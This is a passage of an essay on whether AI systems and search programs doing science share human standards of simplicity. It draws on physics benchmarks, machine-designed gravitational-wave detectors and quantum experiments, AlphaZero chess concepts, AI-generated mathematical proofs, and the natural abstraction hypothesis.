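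### Tests with larger models

Vafa's team also ran a small trial with three 2025 reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining strengths without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Anyone who guessed that the numbers followed an inverse-square law could have worked out all the others from a single known value. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied here. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the study tested whether AI had so far made the leap from predictions to an understanding of the world, not whether it could.

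Researchers have since tested language models on invented physical laws, which the models can't simply recall. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with such laws. In some, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and in another, the force regularly reverses direction. In each of a fixed number of rounds, a model chooses where to release test particles and receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths. It then submits a short explanation of the law and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes if the program's error is below 10 percent on a standard scale and the explanation scores at least 90 percent.

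The best of the eleven models passed about half the worlds. The models consistently failed when the law involved something hidden, such as extra particles or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and extra rounds of experiments helped it less. Like the orbit transformer, it could apparently fit the data without identifying the law behind them. Newer models may do better.

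Benchmarks like this are not designed to detect a different standard of simplicity. In *DiscoverPhysics*, another language model marks the explanations against a human-written list of points, so an equivalent theory in an unfamiliar form could lose marks. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places language models in a simulated room with three balls and defines each hidden law as a change to ordinary physics. Language models have also learned from human writing, including much physics, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an independent mind would choose our laws.

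The orbit transformer is independent of human physics, but it is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence. It is tiny compared with current language models, and it was trained on one narrow task in which using forces offered no advantage. It couldn't choose what to observe, and its task didn't require it to connect planets with falling stones or colliding balls. A superintelligence would presumably face many such problems, and a law that covered all of them could save it effort even if a separate method did slightly better on each.

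The successes are equally hard to extrapolate. When a short context leads a small network to Newton's solution, we learn only how that limit affects that network. A more capable system could keep a long record of each orbit, derive the ellipse from the force, and use either the ellipse or the force depending on the problem, as astronomers already do.

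## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a search program

The networks trained on orbits had to rediscover laws that physicists already knew. Researchers also use computers to design experiments that nobody has thought of, and the designs can look strange to the researchers. When a program designed new gravitational-wave detectors, one of the physicists who had commissioned the designs found no symmetry or beauty in them. The program may have followed a different standard of simplicity, but there is also a more ordinary explanation.

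### How a detector works

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect them with interferometers. A partly reflecting mirror called a beam splitter divides a laser beam in two and sends the halves down perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. Mirrors at the far ends send the light back, and the beams recombine. If the crests of one beam meet the troughs of the other, the beams cancel. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, so the beams no longer cancel exactly and a little more light reaches the sensor.

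### The search

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025) describes Urania, a program that searches for better detector layouts. Even a few parts allow many layouts. Three beam splitters that can each face two ways give 8 combinations. The first has one possible place, and since each beam splitter creates two extra beams, the second has three places and the third has five. That makes 8 × 1 × 3 × 5 = 120 arrangements. Two sensors can be placed on the seven resulting beams in 21 ways, so there are 2,520 layouts in total, or 3,420 if some of the three parts can be ordinary mirrors. With five parts there are about 2.6 million layouts, and with eight there are more than a billion.

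Krenn and his colleagues built a template that contains a huge number of layouts, so they didn't have to test them one at a time. The template is a square grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, a device that treats light differently depending on its direction of travel. Lasers and sources of squeezed light, which has less quantum noise in one property and more in another, feed the grid from three sides, and the sensors are on the fourth.

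Urania adjusts numbers such as the lasers' power, the mirrors' masses and transparency, and the distances between parts. A completely transparent mirror is equivalent to no mirror, so gradually changing these numbers can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid of cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

The program scored each design by how much noise it would have relative to the signal from a gravitational wave. It averaged the logarithm of this ratio over 100 frequencies, so halving the noise at every frequency was worth as much as quartering it at half of them. The score penalized light strong enough to damage the optics or overload the sensors, but not the use of more parts.

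Urania started from thousands of settings, many of them random, and improved them in small steps, using about 1.5 million hours of processor time. It found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, the team first readjusted Voyager's settings for each target.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over readjusted Voyager |
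|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars after they merge | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for merged neutron stars. But a detector that can detect mergers 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should observe about 69 times as many. All of these gains come from simulations that leave out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings.

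### The three-kilometre cavity

Adhikari found the first designs incomprehensible. He said the program "had no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

The team then pruned the most promising designs. They tried making each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if it hardly affected the detector's sensitivity. This step usually removed most of the lasers and sources of squeezed light. Some of the remaining cavities (sets of mirrors with light bouncing between them) only shifted the timing of the light slightly. Few parts of the template could do this directly, so the program had used whole cavities instead. The team replaced each of these cavities with a single mirror.

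After pruning, the general-purpose design still had a three-kilometre cavity, which Quanta Magazine describes as a ring, between the main interferometer and the sensors. The cavity was there to cancel a kind of quantum noise caused by slight fluctuations in the strength of the laser light. Stronger light pushes the mirrors harder and moves them, which changes the phase of the reflected light (the timing of its crests). A gravitational wave also changes the phase, so these pushes can hide the signal.

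Suppose at some frequency, each unit of extra strength shifts the phase by −3 units. A fluctuation of 2 units in strength then shifts the phase by −6. If the sensors measure the phase plus three times the strength, the fluctuation contributes −6 + 6 = 0, and only the signal and the light's original phase noise remain. At lower frequencies the mirrors move further, so the multiplier has to be larger. The long cavity allows the multiplier to vary by changing the mixture of strength and phase by a different amount at each frequency.

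Krenn and colleagues recognised that this was much like variational readout, which the physicist H. J. Kimble and others had described in 2001. According to Quanta, the underlying ideas came from Russian physicists decades ago, and no one had pursued them experimentally. The program's version also sends a little light from the cavity back into the interferometer, which improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

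In other respects, the pruned designs are quite economical. In most of the designs the team examined, the beam splitter at the corner of the L does two jobs for which LIGO uses separate mirrors. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, some of the designs outperform LIGO with fewer components.

It is less clear how well anyone understands the designs. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that half a year of analysis did not reveal the big picture behind them. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, a statement from Krenn's institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the program's tricks as still completely alien to the team. The 2023 paper explains how three simplified designs work, so perhaps the physicists understand particular mechanisms but not why the search favoured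 those combinations.

### Does an untidy design show a different taste?

A search that doesn't reward simplicity will usually produce a design with unnecessary parts. Suppose ten mirrors in a design don't affect its sensitivity, and each has ten possible settings. All ten billion combinations have the same score, but only one makes all ten mirrors fully transparent, so a search from random settings will almost certainly end at one of the others. In the simulation, each part lost a few millionths of the light that reached it, so extra parts had a slight disadvantage, but the pruning showed that many of them hardly mattered.

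The program neglected other things that were missing from its score. The first simplified designs had unacceptably high thermal noise, and the team had to run the search again with a ban on very short cavities. When the team scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program found detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies tested. These flaws don't show that the program preferred thermal noise or narrow peaks, and its untidy designs likewise don't show that it had a rival standard of simplicity. There is no evidence that it preferred untidy designs to equally sensitive tidy ones.

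Klimesch and Krenn say in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that AI-based design has "biases distinct from those of human experts". That is true in the broad sense of inductive bias, but people chose the template and the score that produced those biases.

Simplifying the design for detecting merged neutron stars halved its sensitivity. The number of observable events is proportional to the cube of the sensitivity, so the simpler version would detect about one eighth as many. Some of the complexity was useful, so a mind that could build and operate the original would have good reason to keep it. Such a mind might still agree with us about which version was simpler.

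The program also designed detectors, not theories. It did all its calculations with a simulator that people had written using known physics, so it could not have arrived at different laws. The reasons for keeping a detector simple also differ from those for keeping a theory simple. An unnecessary mirror doesn't make a detector false, but any engineer who had to pay for it and keep it aligned would have a reason to use fewer parts.

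### MELVIN and THESEUS

Krenn's two earlier programs are a useful comparison because one of them simplified its own results. Both designed experiments that produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measurement results are linked even when the particles are far apart. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, the first program, MELVIN, combined lasers, crystals and other parts at random, calculated what each combination would do, and added useful combinations to its stock of parts. Within hours, an early version solved a problem that four physicists had tried for months to solve without success. But Krenn and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's designs.

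One of the program's designs produced so much entanglement that Krenn suspected a bug. He eventually recognised a technique from the early 1990s in which photons from two crystals follow the same paths, so that nobody can tell which crystal they came from. If each crystal alone would produce 1,000 pairs of photons per second, the two together can produce anything from none to 4,000, because the waves add before we square them to get the rate, and (1 + 1)² is 4 while (1 − 1)² is 0. As with the detectors, the program had extended an old human idea in a form that its designers didn't recognise.

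The second program, THESEUS, represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a photon's path, and each line is a crystal that can send one photon down each of the two paths it joins. The program deletes lines until removing any more would ruin the result. Krenn and his colleagues can understand these designs almost immediately.

A square shows why. Suppose each corner is a path with a sensor at its end, and each side is a crystal. If exactly two crystals fire, there are only two ways for every sensor to receive one photon: the top and bottom crystals fire, or the left and right ones do. If the top and bottom crystals make photons in state 0 and the others make photons in state 1, the result is a combination of 0000 and 1111, a famous entangled state that physicists described in 1989. We can see this from the drawing without any quantum mechanics. We can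 also see that removing any side eliminates one of the two ways.

Krenn and Champion write that the idea for THESEUS came partly from the philosopher Henk de Regt. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. The programmers' decision to prune the graphs seems to explain much of the difference between MELVIN and THESEUS, although the programs also searched in different ways. THESEUS measures simplicity by the number of connections, but guarantees only that none is superfluous. A design that needs all nine of its crystals passes the test even if an entirely different design needs only six.

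A simple design can also look wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that PyTheus, a later program from Krenn's team, found a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. The method was simpler than the standard one, which the physicist Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed in 1993, but it was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was a mistake. In December 2024 a team in China confirmed that it worked. Krenn's first reaction to a design is therefore weak evidence that it is complicated.

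### Stuart's defence of ugly experiments

The philosopher Stuart, in *The Future Won't Be Pretty*, argues that an experiment can be ugly and still be good. He calls a design good if it reliably identifies the effect of one variable on another, and beautiful if people enjoy contemplating it. He thinks machines have already produced designs that are ugly but good. He also denies that making a design more beautiful generally makes it more reliable. A simpler design may be easier to understand, but that doesn't make it better at isolating a cause.

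One of his examples comes from the physicist Aephraim Steinberg, whose team wanted a pulse that would put atoms into a particular state. The team designed one from two clean waves. A computer's design looked like a messier version of the same idea, but it worked better in simulations. Steinberg didn't know why, or how much of the mess he could remove without spoiling the pulse.

Stuart attributes the ugliness to how the programs work. People enjoy clear and simple designs because they find them easy to process, but a program that relies on fast calculation doesn't need designs to be easy to process, and nothing in its code favours what people enjoy. He thinks this is an advantage, since such a preference would rule out some solutions. Steinberg adds that people tend to find the elegant solutions themselves and leave the arcane ones to computers. The PyTheus design is an exception because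 it is a simpler method that physicists had missed for almost thirty years.

Stuart's argument works well against the claim that good experiments must be beautiful, but his explanation doesn't cover THESEUS, whose code favours designs that people find easy to read. He considers whether advanced machines might develop tastes of their own, and replies that scientists would have reason to prevent this, because machines without tastes can find solutions we would overlook. But a search that tried layouts with few parts first might sometimes find good ones sooner. Programmers could then have a practical reason to build in a preference for simplicity, even if no person ever read the results.

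McAllister's account of scientists' tastes suggests another objection, that people will come to admire machine designs as they get used to seeing them succeed. Stuart doubts this, because he thinks human preferences for simplicity and symmetry are too deeply ingrained. The history of the ellipse is some evidence against him, though astronomers only had to replace one simple shape with another.

### Standards that don't assume a human scientist

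Krenn and Champion want philosophers to define the aims of science in ways that apply equally to people and machines, and that a computer can measure. The aims they suggest include understanding, curiosity and surprise. For example, some game-playing programs already get a reward for trying actions whose results they can't yet predict. This simple form of curiosity doesn't depend on human feelings, and such programs can learn many games without using the score.

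Krenn and Champion suggest that our limited memory and speed compel us to look for simplified models, and that an advanced system with different resources might develop scientific models that we could not. Simplicity is not, however, one of their essay's ten questions.

A definition can apply to every mind and still give different minds different answers. One measure they discuss, Bayesian surprise, is the amount of information an observer gains by changing its beliefs. Suppose two observers see a result that is nine times as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. The first raises the theory's probability from 50 to 90 percent, which is about 0.53 bits of surprise. The second raises it from 90 to almost 99 percent, which is about 0.10 bits. The same formula gives different values because the observers started with different beliefs, much as a theory's description length depends on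 the reference machine.

Krenn and Champion note that the phrase "without exact calculation" in de Regt's criterion is hard to apply to a program, and for now they prefer to ask whether a machine can teach its insight to someone else. For a physicist, recognising an old trick in a new detector is very different from simulating the whole instrument. A machine that could run the simulation in a millisecond might not need that shortcut, and we couldn't tell from de Regt's criterion alone whether it understood the detector.

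## Chess concepts and proofs from systems stronger than people

A machine can teach its insight to a person, as Krenn and Champion propose, only if that person can follow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried this kind of teaching with chess, which computers have long played better than people. Mathematicians now face a similar task because language models have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

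### How to find a chess concept

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked.

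Schut's team defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, each concept was a linear probe, like the ones Liu's team used on the orbit networks, with one weight for every value in a layer. The weighted sum of those values scored how strongly a position showed the concept.

To find the weights, the team compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines its search had rejected. The chosen line had to score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. Suppose a layer had only three values, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 3, 1 and 1 in a rejected one. A single weight on the second value would separate the two lines. The main layer in the study had 16,384 values, so many lists of weights would work. The team looked for one with the smallest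 total size, which makes most weights zero.

This definition includes a preference for simplicity, measured by the number of non-zero weights. But the weights apply to the network's internal activations, and a concept that needs few of them might take many words to explain to a person. Schut and colleagues taught each concept through chess positions in which it was important, without trying to translate it into words.

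### Filters for teachability and novelty

Before showing any candidate concepts to human players, Schut's team tested whether another network could learn them. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. The team trained it on examples of a concept, tested it on new positions that called for the same concept, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

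The other filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from the patterns in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 initial candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

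The novelty filter measures what happens in games, which doesn't fully reflect what players know. A plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores anonymously as percentages. With four puzzles per concept in each test, they correspond to these numbers:

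| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. These numbers are small, and the fourth player gained only one puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may have improved by picking up the program's general style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. However, the scoring was strict, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

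In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero's seemingly wasteful detour lures the black pawn to h6, which weakens the defence of Black's king. In one line of play, this weakness lets White sacrifice the queen. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained its purpose in a couple of sentences. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn near its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

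The grandmasters could therefore understand some ideas they hadn't found themselves. In another case the teaching seems to have failed, as a player who had correctly valued space over material in the first test rejected a similar plan in the second.

Schut and colleagues suspect that some of the differences between AlphaZero's play and human play come from human limits. Chess teachers give beginners short rules for the opening, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety, and AlphaZero breaks these rules when its analysis supports another move. Human players who are winning also tend to simplify the position to save energy and avoid mistakes. AlphaZero had no such reason to simplify, because its training didn't reward quick wins. The researchers present this explanation as a conjecture, but it fits the view that simplicity serves limited minds.

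The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people couldn't learn, because the researchers selected the concepts for teachability. An idea that nobody could learn from examples would probably have been dropped before a grandmaster saw it. The 97.6 percent doesn't measure what people can't learn either, because the student was a network rather than a person, and the candidates included familiar ideas and ideas that applied to only one position. The researchers also searched only for concepts that a few weights could express, so they may have missed others.

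### A proof about primitive sets

The clearest record of experts simplifying a machine's idea in mathematics involves an old question about whole numbers. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave it to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro. The model found a solution in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

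The problem is about primitive sets, such as 4, 6 and 9, in which no number divides another. If each number n gets a score of 1/(n log n), these three score about 0.18, 0.09 and 0.05, for a total of 0.32. In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that when all the numbers in a primitive set are large, the total can exceed 1 by only a small amount, which shrinks to zero as the numbers grow. Jared Lichtman had proved the best limit, about 1.399.

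*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives several versions of the new proof. One builds a chain of numbers, such as 1, 3, 12, 24, by starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by a number chosen at random. Each number in the chain divides all the later ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the chain reaches each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain reaches every large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n), these probabilities are almost the same as the scores, and the conjecture follows.

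The hard part is finding a chain with the right probabilities. The solution reverses a chain that divides at random. From 12, the random chain divides by 3 with a probability of 44 percent (log 3/log 12), and by 2 or by 4 with 28 percent each (log 2/log 12). Since Erdős in 1935, mathematicians had in effect used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, and so always goes from 12 to 4. With that chain, the same argument gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1. This version of the argument can't do better without further ideas, because it also applies to a wider class of sets, for which 1.78 is the true limit.

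The experts thought better of the model's idea than of its writing. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Lichtman said that the model's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and the mathematician Terence Tao then shortened the proof. Tao said that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, describes the method as very natural in retrospect. The formula behind the new probabilities was already well known in related areas, but nobody had applied it to this kind of problem.

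Part of this praise has an objective basis. The same method gives a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman had proved in 2022, and it settles several other conjectures. The method is elegant because it explains a lot from a few ideas. Some of the authors have ties to OpenAI, but anyone can check how many theorems the method proves. The company Math Inc. translated a version of the proof of the 1966 conjecture into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

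The earlier wrong turn resembles the astronomers' attachment to circles. People had a reason to start with the older chain, since it had produced good results for decades. The model was presumably trained on the same papers, but it didn't follow the habit of starting there.

### Short, easy to follow, or illuminating

A short proof can be hard to follow, and one that is easy to follow may explain little. Another result from 2026 shows that these qualities differ. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that the maximum can never grow as fast as n raised to any fixed power above 1.

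In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this plausible guess that nothing could do much better than the neat arrangement people already had. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that the mathematician Sawin then gave an explicit power, 1.014114.

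The length of this proof in Lean depends on who writes it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines, while an independent version has about 33,000, although both prove the same theorem and assume the same two earlier results. Both would be longer if they also proved those results, and could be shorter if Lean's shared library already contained more of the background. A line count therefore gives only an upper limit on the proof's description length, and that limit depends on what the library contains.

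A computer can check 33,000 lines, but few people would want to read them. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and several other mathematicians give a short version for human readers, which they describe as digested, somewhat simplified and somewhat more general than the model's proof. It still uses infinite class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory. A number theorist may read it quickly, but someone who has worked only on the geometry of points might need months of preparation.

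Explanatory value is also distinct from brevity. Tao writes in his blog post that some of the results on primitive sets have very short proofs if the numbers are treated as a network with something flowing through it. He and his colleagues mostly used random chains instead, giving up some brevity for a method that might explain more, because random chains are also natural and may be more flexible in other problems.

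In the essay *Science with ASI*, Ibn Hamid imagines an oracle that provides a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. People could check every line and still want to know why its new constructions worked and how they were connected. Tao similarly distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. For the problem about primitive sets, AI tools made generating and verifying the proof very fast, but digesting it took longer and needed experts.

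### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published far more proofs than mathematicians could quickly digest. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 300 of the results came with versions that a computer can check. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

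The most widely quoted praise was for a claimed result about the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of this function's important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and the manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. He was judging the result's importance, not the simplicity of the argument. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the manuscript for readability, so it is also a poor guide to the model's own style.

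Other readers were less impressed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, some researchers who looked at the manuscripts found explanations that made no sense, and others complained that answers without clear working give mathematicians little to build on.

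These are first impressions of a few papers, and the paper that the senior colleague rejected might contain an idea as natural as the one about primitive sets. Mathematicians would have to digest a random sample of the manuscripts to find out how often that happens. Experts spent weeks on the proofs about primitive sets and unit distances because the problems were well known and the ideas looked promising. Those proofs were selected, as were the concepts that reached the grandmasters, so we can't use them to estimate what share of machine-made proofs people could simplify.

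### Did the model learn our taste?

When mathematicians call a model's idea natural, they may be recognising the influence of human mathematics on the model. Language models learn from a large amount of human mathematics, and companies often train them further to give answers that people like. A model could therefore produce arguments that suit human taste even if a mind without such training would prefer different ones.

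People can easily mistake human work for a machine's discovery. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website about the problems, didn't know about.

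The proof about primitive sets was new, so copying can't explain all of it. But mathematicians already knew about random chains and the formula for their probabilities. A model that had learned which tools they value and how they usually combine them would have a good chance of finding something they consider natural. Tao's judgement is therefore good evidence that people can absorb the idea, but weak evidence that an independent mind would also find it simple.

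The poor writing doesn't show that the model has a different standard of simplicity, just as the unnecessary mirrors didn't show this about the program that designed gravitational-wave detectors. To learn its standard, we would have to give it several correct proofs of the same theorem and see which it preferred when the choice affected nothing else.

AlphaZero is a more independent case because it learned without human games. But the grandmasters who called its moves clever were expressing their own taste. AlphaZero chose those moves because it estimated that they would lead to better results, and the study didn't test whether it would choose the simpler of two equally good plans. A comparable experiment in mathematics would train a system from only axioms and a proof checker, and let it select which intermediate results to keep. If it kept many of the same ones as human mathematicians,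 it couldn't have learned to do so from our books.

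## The proposal that different learners converge on the same concepts

If a system that had never seen a human book kept many of the same intermediate results as mathematicians, one explanation would be that some ideas suit a subject so well that every good learner reaches them. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed something similar for the physical world, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of a system that keeps what helps to predict its other parts and drops the rest. He thinks some of these summaries are natural, and that many kinds of minds will come to use them.

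The usual example is a gas that has settled in a closed container. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules. If we knew the position and velocity of every molecule in one such cube, nearly all of this detail would be useless for predicting a cube at the other end of the container, because collisions quickly magnify tiny differences and scramble the record of where each molecule has been. But the average energy of the molecules would give us the temperature, to within a few millionths of a degree, and together with the number of molecules it would give us the pressure. Temperature and pressure are the same throughout the container and capture practically everything we can learn about one end of the gas from the other, so even a mind with no interest in elegance would have a reason to keep track of them.

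The weakest form of the hypothesis is that the world contains such summaries, whether or not anyone uses them. A stronger form adds that a wide variety of minds will use them. A still stronger form appears in a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. It holds that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that any system with enough general ability will be able to use nearly all of them, even if its senses and goals are unlike ours. "Discrete" means that there is no smooth range of slightly different concepts to choose from, much as Minsky thought that arithmetic had no close variants.

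### Translating between two minds

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one mind can be sure of expressing its concepts in terms of another's. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about observations that fall into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the two ends of the gas. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a quantity they infer rather than observe. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions.

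The first condition is mediation. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. If H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after we have seen X₁, then

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The temperature of the gas nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it at either end, and once we know it, the details of one end don't help us predict the other.

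If Alice's latent Λ is natural, she can calculate it from any latent Bob chooses, as long as his also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent then accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain anything they have in common. That includes Λ, because X₁ and X₂ each reveal it. If Bob's latent is natural too, he can also calculate it from Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob might use all of X₁ as his latent. This is clumsy, but it does mediate, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. He might also use all of X₂. Alice can be sure of getting her latent in both cases only if she can calculate it from each part alone.

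The result also holds approximately, as Wentworth and Lorell show with a biased coin. Carol tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000, and at first she treats every possible bias as equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because if she knew it, the first batch wouldn't help her predict the second. The bias is also roughly redundant, because she can estimate it from either batch alone. If the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, each batch will usually contain between 775 and 825 heads, so the two estimates will be nearly the same. Only the approximate bias is redundant, since 1,000 tosses are too few to distinguish 80 percent from 80.1.

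Another reasoner might think in odds and say that the coin favours heads by four to one, which is easy to convert into 80 percent. A third might remember the full list of the first 1,000 tosses. That reasoner could calculate the approximate bias from the list, but Carol couldn't reconstruct the list from the bias. The extra detail, such as the order of the tosses, doesn't help predict the second batch.

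Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coarser concept, whether a batch has more heads or more tails. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. (An evenly balanced yes-or-no question has 1 bit of uncertainty.) Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

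### What the theorem assumes

Most importantly, the theorem assumes that both reasoners already make the same predictions about the same observations, so it can't establish whether an alien physicist would reach laws equivalent to ours. It resembles Norton's argument that two theories with the same predictions probably share their central concepts, except that Wentworth and Lorell state exactly which concepts must carry over.

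The reasoners must also divide the observations into the same parts, and each reasoner must have a latent that explains the whole connection between those parts. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. A father's height helps predict his son's, but we can't calculate any quantity from either height alone that would account for the connection between them.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone will use a natural latent where one exists. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, so it should suit a mind that can store or transmit only a little information. It also contains everything we can recover from each part separately, so it should suit a mind that can't rely on any single observation.

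### Do trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

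Huh's team compared vision networks with language networks using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language network and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language networks matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches. The team leaves open whether 0.16 shows strong or weak agreement.

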